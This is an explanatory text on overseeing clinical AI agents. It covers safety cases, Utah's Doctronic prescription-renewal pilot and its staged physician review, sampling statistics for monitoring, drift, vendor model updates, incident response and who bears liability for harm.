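If three of a university laboratory's 12 researchers design molecules, only those three should have accounts on the restricted model, and the named person should close a researcher's account on the day they leave. An agent that only summarises papers doesn't need the restricted model either, so it shouldn't share an account with one that designs molecules.

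The 24-hour deadline will be hard to meet if nobody reads the logs at weekends. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund, so the institution's lawyers should read the terms before anyone plans a project around the model.

Biological safeguards can conflict with privacy safeguards. By default, customers who use Mythos models must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Anthropic plans to let customers store prompts and answers on their own systems instead. Until that is available, a hospital should keep patients' identities out of its prompts, or check that its privacy approvals allow the retention.

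### Are the restrictions too strict?

The case for restrictions is that a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. There is also some evidence of worrying use. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company described five cases in September 2026 and banned accounts. The broadcaster KEYT adds that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days, but couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm.

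Researchers object that these precautions hinder their work. Summarised Essays' *Anthropic please don't ruin bio* (2026) outlines a biologist's argument that all technology can be misused, so Anthropic should have to show that AI in biology is unusually harmful relative to its benefits. The biologist also says slow experiments hold back biology more than a shortage of thinking does. If so, AI would help an attacker less than Anthropic fears, but researchers would also lose less by not having it.

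When few users intend harm, most of even an accurate classifier's alarms will be false, as with medical tests for rare conditions. If 100 of a million users intend harm, and the classifier stops 99% of them and 1% of everyone else, it will block 99 dangerous users and 9,999 legitimate ones. Loosening the classifier would block fewer legitimate users but let more dangerous ones through. Verification avoids some of this trade-off by letting known researchers bypass the classifier.

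Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have set restrictions at the right level. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, calls for independent assessments and more tests with human participants. Such tests could equally show that the restrictions are too loose or too strict.

Some restriction on anonymous users seems justified, given how much harm one of them could do. Blocking a laboratory that has proved its identity and controls its accounts is harder to justify, and the 2026 access programmes partly address this problem. They may still favour large institutions, because a four-person company may struggle to separate duties or spare someone to watch for misuse, even if its research is just as valuable. Such a company could apply jointly with a university partner that already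 has these controls, if the developer's terms allow it.

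## Making the safety case and releasing in stages

Tests, human review and limits on access each stop some of an agent's errors from reaching patients. Before release, someone has to judge whether these measures together stop enough errors, and a safety case sets out that judgement so that others can challenge it. The evidence before release comes mostly from simulated patients and old records, so it makes sense to release the agent in stages, with people checking less of its work at each successive stage. Utah has published unusually detailed documents on doing this for prescription renewals.

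### Building the case

The safety case for the metformin agent supported one main claim with a few smaller ones. A team finds out which smaller claims a case needs by keeping a *hazard log*, a list of what could go wrong, with the causes, the controls, the remaining risk and the person responsible.

English law requires a safety case for health IT in the NHS. The standard DCB0129 applies to the maker of a system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. The 2018 editions are version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160. NHS England has since begun reviewing both, so a hospital should check for newer editions before it starts.

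A hospital can't adopt the maker's safety case without checking it against its own systems. The maker of the clinic's renewal agent could show that the agent never renews lisinopril when the latest potassium result is too high, but only the clinic could discover that its laboratory's results reach the agent six hours late.

NHS guidance suggests rating each hazard from 1 to 5 by combining the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and a 3 is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. Part of the clinic's log might look like this:

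| Hazard | Cause | Controls | Risk before and after controls | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril renewed during pregnancy | The record doesn't mention the pregnancy | The app asks at every request; a "yes" goes to a pharmacist | 4, then 3 | Lead pharmacist |
| Lisinopril renewed despite high potassium | A result arrives late | A program blocks renewals above 5.5 mmol/L or while a result is pending | 4, then 2 | Records manager |
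| Patient runs out of tablets | The agent escalates a request on Friday evening | A pharmacist is on call at weekends | 3, then 2 | Clinic manager |

The pregnancy hazard stays at 3 because its control works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and answers correctly.

### A short case for the renewal agent

Suppose the agent has passed the clinic's tests. The top claim could be that it is acceptably safe for sending 90-day renewals of lisinopril and amlodipine, at an unchanged dose, to the clinic's eligible adults. Four smaller claims would support it:

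1. **It doesn't renew when the record shows a danger.** It made no unsafe renewals in 3,000 past requests and 3,000 live ones in shadow mode.
2. **It finds dangers that are missing from the record (weakest link).** It escalated all 300 simulated patients who had a hidden danger.
3. **It can only renew or escalate.** Staff tried every forbidden action from its account, and the record system refused them all.
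4. **Staff can stop it quickly.** In a weekend drill, they cut off its account within an hour.

The second claim is the weakest because 300 simulated cases without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than simulated ones. The clinic could phone 100 patients after their renewals and ask the same questions again to see how often the app got a wrong answer. It could also have a pharmacist approve every renewal at first.

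A safety case can mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. A clinic can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to argue that the agent shouldn't be released.

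### What Utah allowed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules for a limited time to test an AI product. Its best-known test is of a prescription-renewal agent from the company Doctronic. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

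The state's licensing division agreed that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's AI authorised a prescription renewal. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules and agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber. Privacy law and federal law still applied, and patients kept their right to sue.

A state can't waive federal law, but the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

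A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks the photograph against records in Surescripts, a national prescription network. The agent then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

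The agreement came with a list of about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, lisinopril and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. Doctors normally monitor all three with blood tests.

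Physicians check less of the agent's work in each of three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than the signed agreement requires.

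The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before the office will consider moving that group to the second phase. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients who mostly wanted allergy tablets could have led to unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

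Doctronic must report monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints, any harm it learns of, and how often physicians agree with the agent. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### The first five months

The state published its first substantial results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

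A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had questioned. The figure rose to 97% when a case counted as a success if either physician found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. Physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations too cautious.

Neither article gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 200 requests, for example, the agent would have recommended renewal in 144, and neither physician would have been satisfied in about four of those. The true share of recommended renewals that satisfy neither physician could then be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

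The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. That second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the agent's recommendations.

Doctors also normally disagree with each other some of the time. Slides for the medical board in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This suggests that the agent's judgement resembled theirs, given the same information.

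The state welcomed the agent's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce that caution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. Unnecessary escalations made up at most about 9% of all requests (31% of the 28% that were escalated), so tuning could spare some patients a wait. But the agreement rates were measured before any such tuning, so the company would need to measure them again afterwards.

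### Why agreement doesn't show that patients are safe

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, so they may have had a reason to be lenient. The state has begun an independent review. But the physicians also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, and this more basic problem would remain even with impartial physicians.

Suppose a woman asks to renew her metformin prescription. Her kidney function has worsened since her last test, but she feels well and answers every question honestly. The agent recommends renewal, and a physician who reads the same answers agrees. Because they agree, the case counts as a success, even if the drug later builds up in her body and makes her seriously ill.

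Only follow-up can detect this. Doctronic or the state could contact patients after 90 days, count falls, hospital visits and missed doses, and compare the results with those for similar patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic. The state promised in January to track safety, adherence (whether patients keep taking their medicines) and costs (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

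Early data on harm were reassuring but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards in place made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

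The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but it means the state may have to decide whether to reduce physicians' involvement before it knows whether the pilot helps anyone.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor may adjust a dose, notice a side effect or realise that a treatment has stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without a doctor's review could stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing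 them at the time.

The state refused the next day. Officials noted in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Practising clinicians had also reviewed the plan before launch. The officials offered to share data with the board and consult it on future pilots.

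The state's reply was reasonable for the first phase, when a physician made the final decision and stopping the pilot would have removed that service. It was less convincing on the board's concern about the later phases, which the first phase is meant to prepare for. Consulting the board before launch would have taken little effort. The two sides have since formed a working group, and the office now takes new proposals to the group before approval.

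### The dispute over health records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney results, blood pressure or a diagnosis made last month. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

- **Require it.** Doctronic could renew only if it retrieved the record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
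- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and record the reason if a patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The office chose the second, arguing that a strict requirement would shut out patients who most need the service. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary care often works with less information than critics assume. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics may approve renewals without much review.

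These comparisons are fair, but the first option would have excluded fewer people than the 22.1% suggests. Patients with no doctor could still have gotten a renewal after the free appointment, so only those who also refused the appointment would have lost access. The office also conceded that a full record is most useful for long-term illness, which is the kind Doctronic's patients have.

Its main argument was that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a record matters most. Yet the same memorandum mentions kidney tests for people on metformin, which is on the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory values before Doctronic renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for the diuretic chlorthalidone. A better compromise might be to require recent results for every drug that needs monitoring and only encourage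 sharing the record for the rest, so that someone renewing an antihistamine would face no new barrier.

The office also proposed that anyone renewing a blood thinner first answer questions about bleeding, with any worrying answer going to a physician. Doctronic would have to delete a term stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state has since removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

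### Utah's position in late 2026

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into its partnership with the state. The initial 12 months ended in October, and the law allows up to two one-year extensions. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as running under a state agreement.

Other companies have joined. Legion Health's agent also renews prescriptions, and must escalate any sign of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health went further in September, with an agent that can issue a patient's first prescription. It treats only adults with acne that isn't severe, and chooses creams and other skin treatments from an approved list. August AI's pilot for renewals and Expect Fitness's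 pilot for pelvic floor exercises had not begun by early October.

| Pilot | Physician reviews before sending | Physician reviews everything afterwards | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | 250 requests; over 98% agreement needed | 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement needed | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |

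The figures for Legion, which come from the Utah Department of Commerce, include pass marks. Doctronic's original agreement named the rates to measure but set no pass mark for any of them. Doctronic's agreement rate of 91% would have failed Legion's first test, and so would its more generous figure of 97%. The two companies may define this rate differently, but the state should be able to explain why similar agents face different standards.

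Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also signed contracts in October to test AI tools and report back. By then the office had asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. It plans for approved outside evaluators to examine future proposals.

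The legal position is still unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its agent is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

In November, the office published a draft bill for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic explains that the bill would count review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Review wouldn't count if clinicians checked only a sample, if actions went ahead unless someone objected, or if clinicians had too many cases to judge properly. Agents that act without meaningful review could operate only under a state agreement. This would apply to Doctronic's second and third phases, so a successful pilot wouldn't give the company permanent permission to operate them.

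### What a monthly sample can find

Doctronic's third phase relies on sampling, which can easily miss rare errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 renewals a month and each has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, which means about five harmful renewals a month. If physicians review 10% of renewals, the chance that they see at least one harmful case is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In most months, the sample would contain no harmful renewals. At a 5% review rate, the chance of it containing at least one drops to 22%. At a 10% rate, reviewers would need about six months to have a 95% chance of seeing one. By then, the agent would have made about 30 harmful renewals, and reviewers would not have seen about 27 of them.

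The calculation also assumes that physicians recognise every harmful case they review. If they recognise only half, the monthly chance of detecting harm when they review 10% of cases falls to about 22%.

The earlier phases can also miss the problem, because an agent with this 0.5% rate has a 29% chance of getting through its first 250 cases without a harmful one. It would almost certainly cause harm during the next 1,000, so it matters that physicians review all of them.

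A clinic can improve its odds of seeing a harmful renewal, without reviewing more cases, by focusing on riskier drugs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for drugs such as blood thinners, and three of the five harmful renewals are usually among them. Reviewing those 100 would give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case. The clinic should still review some of the others at random, because it may be wrong about which drugs are risky.

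### ADVOCATE's heart-failure agent

The US government's ADVOCATE programme follows a more traditional route. Its heart-failure agents are to run in shadow mode before they affect care, and randomised trials will then compare patients with and without an agent. An outside evaluator will judge the results, and the plan is to submit an agent to the FDA at about 24 months.

This is slower than in Utah, where patients could use Doctronic's agent within three months of the signing. The extra caution is appropriate because a heart-failure agent changes doses, and a mistake can put someone in hospital within days. Doctronic's agent only continues a treatment that a clinician chose.

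Randomised trials can also measure whether the agent improves patients' outcomes, which agreement rates can't. For example, if the agent cut the proportion of heart-failure patients admitted to hospital during a trial from 30% to 25%, the trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Trials are less practical for rare harms. To detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 0.5% to 1%, a trial of renewals would need about 4,700 patients in each group. Utah's first two phases were originally meant to cover 1,250 patients, with no comparison group. To learn whether AI renewals are as safe as ordinary ones, a state will therefore probably have to combine results from several pilots, which is much easier if every company records the same outcomes in the same way.

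### When to give an agent more autonomy, and when to take it back

In its published answers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that pilots should advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. An organisation can apply the same principle by writing down its rules before release. The renewal clinic's might be:

| Stage | Review | Move on when |
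|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pharmacist approves every renewal | 3,000 renewals have needed no correction for safety |
| 2 | The agent sends renewals; a pharmacist reads them all the same day | Another 3,000 were safe, and follow-up at 90 days finds no more harm than with ordinary renewals |
| 3 | A pharmacist reads 50 a week | The clinic stays here until it writes a new safety case |

At 80 renewals a day, 3,000 renewals take about eight weeks. The 90-day follow-up makes the second stage longer, but a shorter one could miss harm in the last week of a patient's 90-day supply. An outside pharmacist should also reread some of the cases, so that the decision to advance doesn't depend only on people who want the project to succeed.

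The clinic shouldn't reduce review and add new drugs at the same time, because if errors then rose, it wouldn't know which change was responsible. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello, who wrote about the pilot in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), warns of a related problem she calls "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than the original version received.

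Rules for returning to an earlier stage need numbers too. Suppose the clinic accepts one unsafe renewal per 1,000 and reviews 200 renewals a month. At that rate, it would find at least one unsafe renewal in about 18% of months, so a single case should lead to an investigation but needn't mean that the agent has got worse. It would find two or more in fewer than 2% of months, so two cases in a month are a good reason to return to the second stage.

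This rule would still miss a lot. If the true rate rose to 1 in 100, it would be triggered in only about 60% of months. The clinic therefore needs some rules that don't depend on the sample:

- If a renewal may have seriously harmed someone, stop renewing that drug at once and return to the first stage after finding the cause.
- If the supplier replaces the language model, run the new version in shadow mode, then start again at the first stage.
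- If pharmacists fall behind with their reviews, reduce the number of renewals until they catch up.

The clinic also needs enough pharmacist time to return to an earlier stage. Approving every renewal, as the first stage requires, takes a pharmacist about three hours a day. If the clinic gives all of that time to other work once the agent reaches the third stage, its managers will be reluctant to return to the first, even when their own rules require it.

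## Monitoring, updating and answering for harm

A safety case describes an agent, a clinic and its patients at the time of release. All three change afterwards, so the clinic has to keep checking that the case still holds. Suppliers often have no plan for this monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found such a plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

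*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests a division of labour. The developer watches for drift and technical faults, and the organisation using the product checks whether it is safe in its own workflow. For the renewal clinic, that could mean six measures:

| Measure | What the clinic counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Falls, hospital visits and missed doses within 90 days of a renewal | They take months to appear and have many causes |
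| Overrides | Renewals that a pharmacist changes or rejects | Pharmacists may have stopped looking |
| Escalations | Requests passed to a pharmacist, and how many needed it | Fewer may mean better judgement or missed dangers |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 requests | Patients may not know that an AI system was involved |
| Patient groups | All of the above by age, sex, language and site | Small groups produce erratic numbers |
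| Missed actions | Cases in which the agent should have escalated and didn't | Nobody sees them without looking |

Complaints are a good way to find faults that no tester thought of. Canvas Medical, which sells an AI scribe called Hyperscribe, learned from one clinician that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. But the company received only 107 pieces of feedback in three months, according to Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. A month with few complaints may only mean that clinicians were too busy to report faults.

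The clinic can look for missed actions by working backwards from harm. Each month, it could list every patient admitted to hospital with high potassium or a fall, and check whether the agent had renewed a prescription for them in the previous 90 days.

### Why overrides fall

If pharmacists override 8% of the agent's recommendations in January and 3% in June, the agent may have improved or the pharmacists may have become less attentive, and the override rate alone can't show which. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found clinicians override between 46% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, so rates this low are unusual for this kind of software.

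To find out whether the agent has improved or pharmacists are deferring to it, the clinic can have pharmacists decide some requests before they see the agent's recommendation. Suppose they do this for 600 requests between April and June. If they disagree with the agent in about 18 cases (3%), the agent has probably improved. If they disagree in about 48 (8%), pharmacists who see the recommendation first are accepting some they would otherwise have changed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgement first in every case, but a sample takes far less time. The paper also recommends tracking how often the clinician and the model are both wrong, since those errors don't show up as disagreements. As a second check, the clinic can plant errors and measure the share that reviewers catch.

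Averages can hide how individual reviewers perform. In Penda Health's first study of AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. This suggests that clinicians who saw the alerts were learning to avoid common mistakes. But the clinicians who most often left red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) suggests they may have been disengaged.

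Overrides can also fall because the system has stopped giving good advice that doctors often rejected. Singh and colleagues describe 50 doctors whose AI system recommends a heart-failure drug. If 35 of them reject the advice because they have never started a patient on the drug, a system that learns from overrides may classify the advice as bad and stop giving it. A clinic with such a system should count recommendations as well as overrides. It should also ask for the reason when someone rejects a recommendation, because the override alone doesn't show whether a pharmacist knew something missing from the record, disagreed or had no time.

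### A monitoring chart

Serious errors are usually too rare to chart, so the clinic could chart all corrections, most of which are minor, such as fixing a wrong quantity. Suppose pharmacists read 200 renewals a month and normally correct four of them, or 2%. An alarm set at nine corrections a month would go off in about 2% of months even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues argue that every alarm should have a known error rate like this one.

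| Month | Corrections in 200 renewals | | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | ■■■■ | 4 | |
| February | ■■■ | 3 | |
| March | ■■■■■ | 5 | |
| April | ■■■■■■■■■ | 9 | Alarm. A second sample of 200 has 3 |
| May | ■■■■ | 4 | |
| June | ■■ | 2 | |
| July | ■■■■■ | 5 | |
| August | ■■■■ | 4 | |
| September | ■■■■■■■■ | 8 | No alarm |
| October | ■■■■■■■■■■■ | 11 | Alarm. A second sample of 200 has 10 |
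| November | ■■■■■ | 5 | Fault repaired |
| December | ■■■ | 3 | |

April's alarm was false. A clinic with this threshold has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a quick way to check, such as reading a second sample. October's alarm was real. Two samples in a row would both reach nine by chance only about once in 2,500 tries. The pharmacists found that the laboratory had begun filing potassium results under a new code in early September. The agent couldn't read the new results, so it relied on older ones.

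The chart missed the problem in September. Even if the correction rate doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm is only 41% in one month and 79% over three months. Lowering the threshold to eight would raise the monthly chance to 55%, but also raise the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 45%.

### Drift

The new laboratory code is an example of *drift*, a change in patients, practice or data that makes a system perform differently from when it was tested. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure among the causes, and adds that users' behaviour and new guidelines can affect a system.

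A study of 24 US hospitals compared sepsis alerts from Epic's model in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of these alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* says the extra alerts probably disrupted care or wasted rapid-response teams' time.

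Nobody had changed the software, so a hospital that monitored only software updates would have missed the problem. Counting alerts per 100 patients would have revealed it within days. Slower changes are harder to notice. *Validation is not enough* points out that a system becomes closely tied to a hospital's record-keeping and care pathways, which keep changing after the validation study ends.

### When the supplier updates the model

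Updates are common and often beneficial. In one analysis cited by *From model failure to system harm*, 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases. Versions with new instructions and data formats scored about the same as the original, with median scores of 83% to 84%. When the company switched to newer language models, the median rose to about 95%.

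A hospital still needs to know when an update happens. *Version pinning* means the supplier keeps the hospital on a named version until the hospital agrees to change. This gives the hospital time to test the new version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and pinning a model may not pin the filters around it. For example, Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology filter altered which model answered some medical questions, even though the product's name stayed the same.

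The hospital should run each new version on a fixed set of cases and compare individual results as well as totals. Suppose the old version passes 291 of 300 cases and the new one passes 294. The new one corrects eight of the nine old failures but fails five cases that the old one passed. If three of those five involve pregnant patients, the hospital should reject the update despite its higher score.

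Some changes need more than this. Burugupalli and colleagues want a use's risk grade to determine what triggers revalidation. For the renewal agent, which has VITAL's highest grade, the rules might be:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New wording in the agent's instructions, or a new filter | Rerun the fixed cases |
| New laboratory codes, units or record software | Rerun them through the live connection, and check a week of results by hand |
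| New language model | Fixed cases, then shadow mode, then the first release stage |
| New drug, patient group, permission or connected system | New context-of-use statement and risk grade, then full revalidation |
| Confirmed alarm or serious harm | Find the cause, then retest everything the repair affects |

If the agent is a medical device, its maker may also need the FDA's permission for a significant change. The maker can get this in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency reviews along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A maker might plan to retrain its heart-failure agent every year and release the new version only if it passes fixed tests.

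If a maker doesn't follow the plan, for example by releasing a version that missed its pass mark, the FDA would generally consider the device illegal to sell. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. Such a plan suits scheduled retraining better than it suits an agent built on another company's language model, because the agent's maker can't describe in detail how next year's model will differ. The plan also covers only the maker's tests, so the hospital still needs to run its own tests.

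### Losing a model overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models were unaffected. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

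Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so few hospitals can have depended on them, but any that did would have had no time to prepare. If the renewal clinic had lost its agent for those 12 working days, pharmacists would have had to handle about 960 extra requests. That would take 28 hours at 106 seconds each, and longer if they had to phone patients.

The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. A clinic's fallback could be an older model from the same supplier, a model from another supplier, or staff working by hand. An older Anthropic model would have been enough in June, but it wouldn't help if the supplier's whole service failed. Any fallback model must pass the fixed cases beforehand. Staff should also practise working for a day without any agent.

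Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter in the restored service that sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flags harmless programming work more often. If an agent was writing code to analyse trial data, some of its steps could therefore have been sent to the other model. A clinic should retest a restored service before relying on it again.

### Responding to an incident

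Suppose that in October, before anyone at the renewal clinic has noticed the new laboratory code, a hospital phones. A 71-year-old man has a potassium level of 6.7 mmol/L, and the agent renewed his lisinopril last week. The clinic should act in this order:

1. **Stop.** Block the agent from renewing lisinopril, and pass waiting requests to pharmacists.
2. **Protect patients.** Tell the hospital what the agent did, then look for others at risk. At 40 lisinopril renewals a day for 30 working days, there are 1,200 to check. A program can compare them with the laboratory's own records, and pharmacists can phone everyone with a high result the same day.
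3. **Preserve the logs.** Before anyone repairs anything, save the trajectory, the model version, the instructions and the data as the agent saw them. Ask the supplier to keep its copies too.
4. **Report.** Tell the patient, the supplier and any regulator that requires a report.
5. **Investigate.** Ask why each safeguard failed. Here, the program that blocks renewals at high potassium read the same database as the agent, so both missed the new results.
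6. **Decide on restart.** Someone outside the project should confirm that the repair works and that the fixed cases now include this failure. The agent then returns to the first release stage.

The law requires some of these reports, mostly when the software is a medical device:

| Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death that a device may have caused, to the FDA and the maker; a serious injury, to the maker | 10 working days |
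| US device maker | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Usually 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU or British device maker | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU or UK organisation holding the data | A privacy breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours |

The US reporting rule for hospitals doesn't cover physicians' offices. If the renewal clinic counts as one, it has no duty to tell the FDA about the man's potassium, though it can report voluntarily. If the agent isn't legally a device, its maker may have no duty to report either.

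Incident reports are a poor guide to how often AI harms patients. *From model failure to system harm* points out that nobody has an estimate of the rate, because the reports don't show how many patients the AI was used on. Among 266 reports on devices with machine learning, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Near misses are normally far more common than injuries, so most probably went unreported. In a separate study, 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices had been recalled.

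The FDA's public database of device problems wasn't designed for AI. Researchers had to search it by maker and product name for *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and the main category closest to AI covers all software problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the system captures problems specific to AI. Staff may also not know that AI was involved. A doctor who treats the man's high potassium may record it as a side effect of lisinopril and never learn that an AI agent renewed the prescription. A hospital can improve its own records by adding a question about AI to its incident form and marking every order an agent places.

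### Who is responsible for harm

Participants in a workshop described in PHTI's *Clinical AI* thought widespread adoption would depend partly on clarity about legal liability. The law doesn't yet provide much clarity. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how responsibility is shared when a person and an AI system decide together.

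The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they know the patient, can refuse bad advice, and may check more carefully if they are liable. Holding them responsible is fair when they have the information and time to check, but much less fair when a pharmacist has 36 seconds per draft and cannot see the missing potassium result.

The organisation chooses the agent, sets the pharmacists' workload and controls the local data, and it is usually best placed to notice a new laboratory code. But a small clinic can't inspect a language model, and making the clinic pay for hidden faults could discourage it from using helpful tools.

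One argument for making developers pay for harm is that they can fix a fault for every customer at once and spread the cost of insurance across them. Some developers already accept this responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, has said that it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Utah wanted Doctronic to delete a term denying liability for malpractice. But developers can't control how a clinic uses their products, which is the argument against making them pay for all harm.

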